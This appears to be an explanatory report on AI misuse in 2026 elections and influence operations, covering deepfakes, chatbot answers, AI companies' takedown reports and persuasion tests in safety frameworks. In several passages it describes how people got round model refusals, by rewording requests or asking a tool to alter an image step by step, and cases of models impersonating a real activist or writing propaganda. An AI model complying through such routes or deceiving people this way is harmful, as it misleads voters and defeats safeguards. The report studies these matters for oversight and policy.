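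Chatbots did much better on older stories. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026), reporters asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled in June. Every chatbot corrected the false premise. Fact-checkers had covered the story by then, so this result doesn't contradict the failure in Texas. A propagandist who wants a chatbot to repeat a lie would do best to release it shortly before people vote.

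Brandt argues that the chatbots gave the accusation "the authority of an answer rather than a post" and helped it reach a much wider audience. The first claim is plausible, but NewsGuard's test does not establish the second because it recorded the chatbots' answers and not how many voters asked. Someone who asked whether Talarico faced such an accusation had probably already heard about it, in which case the chatbots would have confirmed the rumour to more people than they introduced to it.

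Talarico won. That does not mean the video cost him nothing, since he might have won by more without it.

### Spending on AI-generated advertisements

Domestic campaigns produced far more AI content than any foreign operation found in the midterms. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cites a count by the journalism institute Poynter that put spending on these ads at more than 3,000 times the 2024 level.

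Earlier counts by the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, show how quickly the total grew. The figures come from its May report (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*), its September update (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026) and press coverage of its October count. The last row is Poynter's count, which may use a different method.

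| Date of count | AI advertisements found | Spending on them | No disclosure of AI | From the Republican side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | 52% | 70% |
| September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% | 80% |
| October 2026 | 220 | $137 million | More than 70% | More than 80% |
| After the vote | Not given | $187 million | Not given | 90% |

The number of advertisements in the October row comes from *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The disclosure rate comes from Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). The party share comes from a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026).

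The Wesleyan researchers find these advertisements through news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing, and say they certainly miss some. Part of the growth could therefore come from more journalists looking for AI. But 20 of the 33 advertisements in the May count had first appeared since the start of April, so much of the growth was real.

The total is also an estimate of what sponsors paid to show any advertisement made or enhanced with AI, whether the AI supplied the central lie or a background image. According to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*, which uses official filings, candidates for the House and Senate raised $3.33 billion and outside groups spent $3.69 billion. The AI advertisements come to less than 3% of those two amounts combined, and some of them were for governors' races.

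Many of the advertisements were deceptive. Xinhua reports that one showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America". *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) describes a conservative nonprofit group that used AI advertisements to distort Talarico's words and positions. But the sponsors published these attacks openly, so opponents and journalists could answer them and voters could blame the sponsors. Leaving out a disclaimer usually broke no rule. No federal law requires one, and a Texas bill that would have required one passed the state House but stalled in the state Senate, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

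In September, *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* (Brumfiel, 2026) said it was unclear whether the advertisements would bring out voters. After the vote, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reported that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use the advertisements. The election results don't establish the headline's claim that the advertisements didn't sway voters. The Republican defeat is weak evidence that they failed, because a party that expects to lose has more reason to spend on attacks. The overall result would look much the same whether the advertisements saved some Republican votes, cost some, or did nothing.

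### Campaigns' text conversations with voters

The AI text conversations that some campaigns held with voters are much closer to what researchers test. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in a strongly Republican part of West Virginia. Parsi is "personally pretty against AI" and wants to restrict data centres, but he decided to use AI as another way to make voters feel heard. The campaigns give a model approved material and instructions, and it can then hold thousands of conversations in a day. Some campaigns mainly want to learn what voters care about, while others try to change voters' minds.

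Judging by the reply rates discussed earlier, only about one person in 100 has a long exchange with such a system. None of the campaigns has published a comparison between voters it texted and similar voters it didn't, so there is no measured effect on votes to compare with the laboratory results.

### What chatbots say and make about elections

Voters can also ask chatbots about elections themselves. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that in October, the Pew Research Center found that only 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, well below the share who told other pollsters they planned to. AI summaries in search results reach more people. In an American Association of Political Consultants Foundation survey reported by Xinhua, about 40% of voters had already received election details from such a summary, but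 only 1% considered AI their most credible source.

Jonathan Nagler of New York University examined conversations with Grok and ChatGPT and found that users asked factual questions, such as when the election was, much more often than they asked whom to vote for. Kevin Greene of Princeton found that chatbots' answers about who could vote, and when, where and how, were correct about 92–95% of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish. If 8% of adults each asked one such question, about 4 to 6 adults in every 1,000 would have received a wrong answer. These errors were unintentional, so they are not misuse, but they give a baseline for judging a deliberate attempt to mislead people about voting.

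Campaigns have started trying to influence chatbots' answers. Xinhua describes a tool from the left-wing group Run for Something that tracks how chatbots describe candidates and suggests ways to change those descriptions, and a conservative group has studied which sources the chatbots cite.

The Brennan Center, a legal institute that works on voting rights, tested whether AI tools would help someone spread election falsehoods. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the results. The researchers first sent six chatbots messages containing false claims, such as that voting machines were rigged. They based the messages on social media posts by people who deny election results. All six chatbots refused to endorse the claims, even under pressure, though they made some small factual errors.

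The safeguards on images, video and audio were much weaker. Every tool the researchers tested produced convincing fakes, including a person stuffing a pile of mail ballots into a drop box and an official-looking government memo about millions of ineligible voters. Some tools refused only in part. When asked to show someone tampering with mail ballots, Runway drew ordinary letters instead, and Gemini then changed the letters to ballots on request.

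Repeat tests in October gave mixed results. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April. ChatGPT had become safer and now drew cartoons instead of realistic scenes. Safeguards and failures found in spring may therefore be gone by election day.

These tests measure whether a tool complies with a request. They do not show that anyone believed the images, or that AI gave forgers much new ability, since a fake memo is easy to make with ordinary software.

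### Doubt about genuine evidence

If convincing fakes are common, a politician can call real evidence fake. Donald Trump did this in August 2024, when he claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to invent the crowd in a photograph of her rally at Detroit's airport. The crowd was real, and many people had filmed it.

Most recordings have fewer witnesses. *Was the Talarico Audio AI?* (Saul, 2026) covers an argument in October 2026 over whether a viral audio clip of Talarico was AI-generated. The argument shows how readily people now raise AI as an explanation, which is reasonable when the candidate is also the target of real deepfakes. It is not a documented case of someone escaping blame for something they really said.

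Chatbots don't help much to settle such arguments. When the Brennan Center's researchers showed chatbots fake images and asked whether they were authentic, most chatbots got it wrong, even about images they had generated themselves. Ahmed reports that they still failed after a California law began requiring companies to offer free tools for detecting AI-generated media. This kind of harm is especially hard to count, because a voter who dismisses a true story looks the same as one who never cared about it.

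### Elections outside the United States

The record elsewhere is similar. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. This was an unusually direct attempt to mislead voters, since anyone who believed it would have had no reason to vote for her, but she won by a landslide.

*Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) describes a Canadian case in which at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts showed real influencers' faces, with AI voices and redrawn lips, reading political scripts. The accounts began posting in August 2026, during trade talks with the US and ahead of several votes, including Quebec's election. By November they had posted 3,201 videos with 22.1 million views, an average of about 6,900 per video, and the same person may account for many of those views. Most of the content was about the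 trade war rather than candidates, so it would be hard even to say which vote it might have affected.

### Why an effect on a result is so hard to establish

An election has no control group, because it happens only once and researchers cannot observe the same Texas election without the video. Comparing people who saw the video with people who did not would not solve this, because people who follow political accounts on X in October differ from other voters in many ways. The economy, the candidates, the president's popularity and billions of dollars of other advertising also affect the result.

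The likely effects are also too small for polls to detect. Suppose, very generously, that each of the 850,000 first-day views of the Talarico video came from a different Texas voter, and that one in 200 of those voters switched to his opponent. Talarico would lose 4,250 votes and his opponent would gain them, moving the margin by 8,500 votes, or less than a tenth of a percentage point in an electorate of nine million. A normal poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. To detect the change, polls before and after the video would each have to question several million people, and even then they could not show that the video had caused it.

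Yet 8,500 votes could decide a close race, so an effect can be large enough to change who wins and still be far too small to detect.

A study that finds no effect has ruled out only effects larger than its margin of error. Even the eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive assistant, which had thousands of participants, could not rule out an effect of more than 3 points. The reviews of the 2024 elections have no margin of error because they did not measure votes. They make it unlikely that AI swung a national election by many points, since someone would probably have noticed an unexplained swing that large, but they cannot rule out that AI changed a few thousand votes in one state.

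The same caution applies to claims of harm. Views, spending and the number of fakes measure activity. Neither these figures nor Talarico's victory is evidence of whether any votes changed.

### What would count as evidence

Better evidence is possible for some of these acts, mostly where someone controls or records who receives the message.

- **Text conversations.** A campaign could leave some voters off its list at random, but the comparison would need to be enormous. If 1% of those texted have a long conversation, and it shifts the vote of those people by 5 percentage points, the average effect on the whole list is only 0.05 points. By a rough calculation, detecting that would take about 16 million voters in each group. It would be much more efficient to wait until people reply, and then randomly give them either a persuasive conversation or a neutral one. About 1,600 people per group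 would then be enough, provided that they answered a survey about their vote afterwards.
- **False instructions about voting.** American states record who voted, though not for whom. After a call like the one in New Hampshire, investigators with the list of numbers could check whether the people called turned out less than similar people who were not. This would be most convincing if the caller had picked the numbers more or less at random.
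- **Fake videos.** A platform knows which users saw a video before it was removed. Researchers with access to those records could survey them alongside similar users who logged in shortly after the removal, and ask both groups what they believe about the candidate. This would measure belief, which is easier to change than a vote.
- **Doubt about real recordings.** Researchers could show people a genuine recording, randomly add a politician's claim that it is fake, and see how many stop believing it. This would measure how well the excuse works, though not how often politicians benefit from it.

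Platforms and AI companies hold the most useful records of covert operations. Without those records, outside researchers can describe the fakes they find but are unlikely to learn who saw them.

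## Propaganda: what AI adds to influence operations

An AI company can notice an influence operation while the people behind it are still choosing targets and writing posts, whereas a social media platform usually notices it once the posts are circulating. AI companies now publish reports on operations they have banned, and these are the best source on what propagandists do with AI. In the 2026 cases, AI mostly saved labour, letting one person do the work of a small newsroom. It rarely brought an audience, and the operations that could reach many people mostly relied on outlets or accounts that already had a following.

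### What AI does at each stage

The people running an influence operation have to choose an audience and a message, invent people or outlets to deliver it, write the material, get it published and make it look popular. They also have to manage staff and report to whoever is paying. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine operations that used Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describe others that used ChatGPT. Together, these operations used AI at every stage.

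| Stage | Example of AI use | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Sorting Malaysian voters by constituency, using census and electoral data, to find divisions over race, religion and royalty | Anthropic |
| Personas | Inventing biographies and profile photos for reporters who did not exist | Anthropic |
| Content | Writing tweets about Kenyan politics in batches of exactly 50 | Anthropic |
| Distribution | Writing code to log in to accounts on several platforms and manage them | OpenAI |
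| Engagement | Writing admiring comments under the operation's own articles | OpenAI |
| Management | Scoring radio staff's articles for political loyalty, then recommending whom to fire | Anthropic |

AI most clearly helps influence operations by increasing their volume. One person in rural Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts and a program called "fake_news_3.py" to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories supporting the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. The stories were for video livestreams aimed at villagers who read little. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake local news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The agency sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, apparently depending on who was paying.

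Iranian state propaganda bodies also used Claude to write campaign plans and doctrine manuals. Anthropic judged that this work would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. A persuasion test would not measure this kind of work or translation.

In other operations, AI played only a small part. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, which published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that the operators had copied 34 of them from elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site, and these posts led OpenAI to the rest of the operation.

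Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks misuse of Google's own models and activity across the wider internet, reached a similar view in May 2026. It saw propagandists from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia using AI for research, writing and translation, but found that none of this had given them a breakthrough capability. It did report a notable refinement by a pro-Russian campaign, which added a false ending to a real journalist's video report, probably using an AI clone of the journalist's voice. Google's assessment may already be somewhat dated. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that by September Google was describing a shift towards more autonomous use of AI, though mainly in cyberattacks.

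### A propagandist that holds conversations

One of Anthropic's cases is much closer to a persuasion experiment than the rest. People linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. They then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, were unaware that an AI was involved. They also built psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran from about 52,000 archived messages.

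This matters because the sceptics' best argument about propaganda is that operators seldom hold the kind of conversation that experiments measure. In this case they did, and they got people's attention by impersonating someone whose messages those people already read. But Anthropic does not report whether the conversations changed anyone's mind. This kind of impersonation also works only on people who know the person being impersonated, so an operator would need to impersonate a great many people to reach a whole country.

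### What happens when a model refuses

In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, that the operators ran themselves.

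The refusal therefore probably hindered this operation very little. For a large state operation with its own models, access to the best American chatbot seems convenient but not essential. The campaign also did poorly. The videos OpenAI found had single-digit views, and the user reported that the platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

Refusals limited some of the worst requests. The Russian operator behind a radio station in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. In the Malaysian case, the operator responded to refusals by negotiating milder wording until Claude helped. A worker in Russian state media told Claude to drop the warnings from text it had marked as unverified and present everything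 as confirmed.

As with romance scams, a safeguard that checks requests one at a time will miss much of this activity, because millions of honest users also routinely rewrite news stories, schedule videos and edit paragraphs to sound less like a machine.

### Whether AI-written propaganda persuades

Researchers have known for some time that AI can write propaganda about as well as professional propagandists. Josh Goldstein and colleagues tested this in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), using six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert Russian or Iranian campaigns. For each article, they gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, a sentence or two containing the article's main point, along with unrelated propaganda articles as examples of the style. They then asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with the claims.

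| What people read | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the subject | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's article | 43.5% |
| The real propaganda | 47.4% |

GPT-3's articles produced a rise of 19 percentage points, compared with 23 for the original propaganda. When a person improved the instructions or discarded the weaker articles, GPT-3's output could do as well as the originals. Since a now-obsolete model almost matched professional propagandists, today's models can presumably match them without help. But the originals may not have been very good, and the participants were paid to read articles most people would never have come across.

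*Generative propaganda*, a 2025 paper by Morgan Wack and colleagues, examines DCWeekly, a site with links to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. The site had mostly copied other outlets' articles, but in September 2023 it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them with a political slant. Researchers discovered this partly because some of the published articles still contained the instructions to the model. After the change the site published more articles, on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

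That is the best direct evidence on what AI adds to a working propaganda site, and it shows more output with no visible loss of quality. It does not show that the articles became more persuasive. It also compares only one site before and after adopting AI, with no similar site that continued without it, so the operators might have expanded anyway because of a bigger budget or the approaching American election.

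More output helps only if people read it, and one of OpenAI's cases shows how much that depends on who posts it. A user linked to Rybar, a large pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, generated seven tweets with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them, each posted by a different account. The most-viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

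OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than AI authorship. The number of followers does seem to have mattered, although six tweets is a tiny sample and their texts were not identical. AI wrote all six, so comparing them cannot show whether AI authorship helped or hurt. Still, it is hard to imagine any wording that would have given the account with 827 followers an audience of 150,000.

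### Writing for chatbots instead of people

Some propaganda may be meant for chatbots to read. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone visits the sites, so the group suspected that the aim was to get the articles into chatbots' answers. American officials and researchers were still worried about this before the 2026 midterms, according to Drozdiak.

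An article can reach a chatbot's answers by two routes. The developer may include it in the model's training data, where it competes with everything else written on the subject, or the chatbot may find it when searching the web to answer a question. The second route is much faster and works best in a "data void", as with the fake Talarico video.

Estimates of how often chatbots repeat Russian disinformation vary widely. In March 2025 NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread, and they repeated the claims 33% of the time. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues published a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* disputing the idea that Russia was successfully "grooming" chatbots. Of the 416 answers they collected from four chatbots, only 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, usually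 with a warning that the source was disputed or unverified.

Part of the gap comes from the questions the studies asked. NewsGuard tested only claims that the network was known to have spread, and a third of its prompts imitated someone trying to produce misinformation, so its figure is closer to a worst case. Alyukov and colleagues found references to the network mainly on narrow subjects that better sources had not covered, and they argue that this lack of coverage explains the results better than deliberate manipulation does. Neither study measured how often real users ask such questions, and the chatbots have changed since.

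If the data-void account is right, publishing millions of articles is mostly wasted effort, because a few articles on a neglected subject would be enough. But an operator who can produce articles cheaply can still cover thousands of neglected subjects in many languages, and the French agency designed its articles to raise its sites' standing with search engines. An AI company can stop its chatbot from citing known Russian sites, but that will not help much against a site like "Malaysia Pulse", a fake outlet that removed the original source from Russian and Chinese state media articles and republished them under invented bylines.

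### How investigators grade impact

OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published in 2020. It grades an operation from One to Six by how far it spreads beyond its own accounts. In the reports described here, the companies graded 14 operations.

| Category | Meaning | Operations graded in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One | Stays in one community on one platform | 3: Kenyan tweets and two Chinese campaigns about American technology policy |
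| Two | Appears on several platforms but does not spread beyond its own network | 3: the French agency, the Malaysian platform and the Mojahedin |
| Three | Reaches several communities on several platforms | 5: Rybar, the Burke Institute, Iranian state bodies, the Bangladeshi livestreams and a campaign directed by the United Arab Emirates |
| Four | Breaks out into other media, such as newspapers or radio | 3: see below |
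| Five and Six | Celebrities amplify it, or it leads to a policy response or violence | None |

The three operations in Category Four reached that category through existing media. The Central African operation broadcast every day on a radio station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, had created in 2017. Another planted articles on Argentinian news sites defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina. The third placed pro-Russian articles in African news outlets under the name of "Dr Manuel Godsin", an academic who does not seem to exist. The last two did badly on social media. The Argentinian operation's typical Facebook post got fewer than ten reactions.

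Of the 14 graded operations, only these three and Rybar, whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers, clearly had access to a large real audience. Anthropic's ninth case, which it did not grade, belongs with them because staff and contractors were using Claude to write for the Russian state outlets Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT. All five operations either already had an audience or used someone else's. The Burke Institute is a borderline case, since its social media posts got few views but its associated Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers.

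An operation can get a high grade without reaching a large audience. Rybar ranks below the Godsin articles because no mainstream outlet picked up its content, though it may well have had many more readers. The Bangladeshi operation is in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although Anthropic found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them.

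The scale also doesn't measure whether anyone believed the message, which is a serious gap for operations aimed at a few powerful people. The Emirati campaign drafted testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council and compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament. Influencing one UN decision might achieve more than a video with a million views, but Anthropic could not confirm whether the campaign's material reached its intended audience.

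### Who is missing from the reports

In *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, a review for the Brennan Center, Tisler (2026) says the reports from technology companies and independent monitors offer "a glimpse" of foreign tactics. The companies choose which of the operations they catch to make public, and Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. The grades therefore cannot establish a trend. Eight of these 14 operations scored above Two, compared with none of the five in OpenAI's first report, from 2024, but the companies may have become more selective about what they publish.

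Clumsy operations are probably easier to catch than skilled ones, so known cases can greatly understate the share of operations that are skilled. As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 80 clumsy operations and 20 skilled ones, and companies catch half of the clumsy ones but only a tenth of the skilled ones. They would catch 40 clumsy operations and 2 skilled ones. Skilled operations would then make up a fifth of all operations but only about a twentieth of known cases.

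Operators who run open-weight models on their own computers are even less likely to appear, because no AI company can see their prompts. The Chinese "cyber special operations" became known only because one participant used ChatGPT to tidy up reports about them. Similar operations with more careful staff may well exist.

A low grade can also result from early detection. Anthropic says it stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so we can infer little from their failure about how they would have done if left alone. Conversely, some figures in the files are boasts. According to its dashboard, the Malaysian platform's fake accounts generated millions of views for one official, but a company selling influence has good reason to inflate such numbers, and Anthropic could not verify them.

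The companies also have an interest in what they report. Reporting a banned operation shows that a company is vigilant, while reporting that its model had helped to swing public opinion would be very damaging. OpenAI had a further interest in its June report, because one of the two Chinese campaigns complained that AI data centres were raising Americans' electricity bills. OpenAI needs data centres and benefits if people associate that complaint with Beijing. To its credit, OpenAI said in the report that the campaign exploited existing public concerns, and that it found no sign the campaign had shifted opinion.

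Tips from outsiders partly correct for these problems. Anthropic began its investigation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who track Wagner, and its Kenyan case after a tip from OpenAI. OpenAI began its case about the fake Dr Godsin after a lead from Meta. This kind of cooperation was weakening in the United States before the midterms. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who describe less contact between the federal government and its state and industry partners.

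Outside investigations could also help measure the bias. If journalists and researchers who start from the published propaganda keep finding AI-assisted operations with much larger audiences than those the AI companies catch, the companies' reports understate the threat. The Central African case is weak evidence of this, since it began with an outside tip and was the only one of Anthropic's graded operations to reach Category Four.

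## Whether a persuasion test should decide how a model is released

The recorded scams, election fakes and influence operations all came after the models involved were released. A developer that wants to act before release has to rely largely on tests, and the leading developers disagree about whether a persuasion test is good enough. Google DeepMind has set a level of manipulative skill that would trigger extra precautions. OpenAI used to rate its models on persuasion, but stopped in April 2025.

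### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety rules in September 2025. Version 3.1 of those rules, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), still includes it. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

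A model that reached the threshold could still be released, but Google DeepMind would first have to build safeguards, test them, and convince an internal review body that the remaining risk was acceptable. The reviewers could consider other companies' models. If those were equally capable and less well protected, releasing Google DeepMind's model would add little risk.

Google DeepMind's framework recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of the model, partly because the company expects harm from manipulation to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself. That is plausible for propaganda but less so for scams, because a victim can lose their savings in an afternoon.

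No Gemini model is known to have reached the threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test on 610 people in the UK. Of these, 421 talked to a model that was instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use, while the other 189 read cards. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the cards on most measures but was not detectably more effective than its predecessor. It did not come near the alert threshold, which is set lower to give early warning. Outside testers also sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and few of its answers were overtly harmful.

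Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and again below the alert threshold. Google has released newer models since.

None of these documents gives a figure for the alert threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how close 3.6 is. The odds ratio also depends on the test. In the larger study by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro reached 4.76 in one of the finance experiments. An odds ratio of 3.6 could mean that the share of people who changed their minds rose from 20% to 47%, or from 2% to 7%. The outside review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* is positive about the update overall but criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

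### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In its original Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and rated each risk from low to critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium" on persuasion by the time it dropped the category. Fortune (2025) reports that the company had said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk. Dropping the category therefore removed a constraint on releasing models rated one level higher on persuasion, though this does not show that OpenAI dropped it for that reason.

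OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the revised version, tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. There is a plausible route to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the capability that leads to it.
3. The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. The harm is new, in the sense that nobody could have caused it with the tools available in about 2021.
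5. People would feel the harm at once, or there would be no feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI says that persuasion does not meet the criteria, but it does not say which ones persuasion fails. Severity is the most obvious candidate. All the losses reported to the FBI's complaint center in 2025, whether or not they involved AI, came to $20.9 billion. That is about a tenth of $200 billion, the least that the criterion's "hundreds of billions" could mean. A stolen election could be a disaster, but the harm would be hard to measure in deaths or financial losses.

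It is easier to argue that persuasion counts as a new risk. Scams and propaganda are old, but OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if people could not have achieved it on the same scale or at the same cost with existing tools. The strongest argument for worrying about AI scams is that AI makes scams cheaper.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company relies instead on its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The company also supports technical standards and state laws that would help people trace the origin of AI-generated content. Fortune reports that experts were divided over the revision as a whole, with some praising its clearer risk categories. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts some of the changes but objects to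 dropping persuasion. It also argues that a company should defend against threats it cannot yet describe in detail, as well as those it can.

Harmful manipulation reappeared in May 2026 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The document sets three risk levels each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring models after release may address manipulation better than testing them beforehand. When it announced the document, OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks, so persuasion is still not one of the risks that can delay a release under the Preparedness Framework.

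### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic's approach has been closer to OpenAI's. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to dangerous capabilities, mentioned highly persuasive models in a footnote. The company said it did not yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it. The dangerous-capability tests in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, have focused on weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. Much of the public evidence on manipulation involving Claude comes from Anthropic's reports on banned accounts and from outside tests, such as one by Kowal and colleagues that measured how often models attempt harmful persuasion.

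xAI does test for manipulation before release, but with a game between two models. One tries to get the other to say a secret codeword within 15 turns, without using the word itself or letting the other guess it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that Grok 4.20 won 8% of games against an older, smaller Grok model, and that Grok 4 had won 13%. The company calls this a particularly simple test and concludes from the poor score that the model's persuasive ability does not pose a significant risk.

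A low score on the codeword game cannot establish that a model is bad at changing people's minds. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, Grok 4 was bad at the game but still persuaded about 12% of people to support its side of a policy question. The game might be useful for finding models that are unusually good at trickery.

### What the European rules ask

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how they can comply. The Code lists harmful manipulation as one of four such risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the same four in a sample safety framework for companies.

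Signing the Code has not led companies to adopt a common test. OpenAI's framework, which serves as its public summary for the Code, says the company is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. Its definition mentions influence operations and election interference but not fraud, even though the evidence of harm from misuse is strongest for fraud.

Article 5 of the Act applies to anyone who sells or uses an AI system in the EU, not only to the largest developers. It bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only if several conditions are met at once. A developer can test for some of these conditions before release.

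| Condition in Article 5 | What a developer can measure before release |
|---|---|
| The system uses a manipulative or deceptive technique | How often a model uses such tactics, with or without instructions to do so |
| The technique appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision | Very little directly, though researchers can ask people what they understood or noticed |
| The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made | The average difference from a control group, in decisions with low stakes |
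| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Almost nothing, because research ethics rules out causing the harm, and its likelihood depends on who uses the model and on whom |

The last condition distinguishes the legal test from a persuasion score. A model that raises money for a real charity and one that raises money for a fake charity could get the same score, but only the second is likely to cause significant harm. They could even be the same model with different instructions. Article 5 is therefore suited to judging a particular system or use, but is little help in deciding how persuasive a general-purpose model can be before it needs extra safeguards.

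### The case for a threshold

The best argument for a threshold is that it makes a company test for persuasion. Google DeepMind now runs experiments on real people as part of its safety testing, and has published the materials so that others can repeat them. OpenAI stopped testing specifically for persuasion when it stopped tracking persuasion as a risk. If its next model were twice as persuasive as the last, outside researchers might be the first to discover this, and they could do so only after the release.

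A threshold also gives a company a reason to act early and tell the public. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that, after testing an upcoming model, Astra, the company could not rule out the highest level of cyber risk in its framework. OpenAI published this the day after it reached that conclusion. It has no threshold for persuasive skill that would prompt a similar announcement.

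Monitoring after release also allows some harm to happen before anyone detects it. It can work quite well for a company that runs its own model and can see who is using it, as the bans on scam networks and influence operations show, but it works badly for open-weight models, which the developer can neither monitor nor take back. OpenAI's preference for monitoring therefore makes much more sense for ChatGPT than for the open-weight models it released in 2025. For an open-weight model, testing before release is the developer's only chance to find a problem in time to act on it.

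### The case against

A persuasion test mostly measures the ability to find the facts that matter to someone and explain them clearly, which helps a doctor's chatbot as much as a propagandist's. A model could therefore cross the test's threshold simply because its developer made it better at explaining things. Limiting that ability would make the model worse for everyone, but the developer could instead respond by blocking impersonation or watching more closely for scams.

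Nobody has established what score would be dangerous. Google DeepMind compares its model with cards, xAI counts wins in a codeword game, and academic researchers compare models with debaters or advertisements. None of these scales has a point at which fraud or election interference is known to increase sharply. A biology test can at least show whether a novice completed the steps needed to make a dangerous agent. Persuasion seems to have no equivalent threshold, since a slightly more persuasive model presumably succeeds slightly more often.

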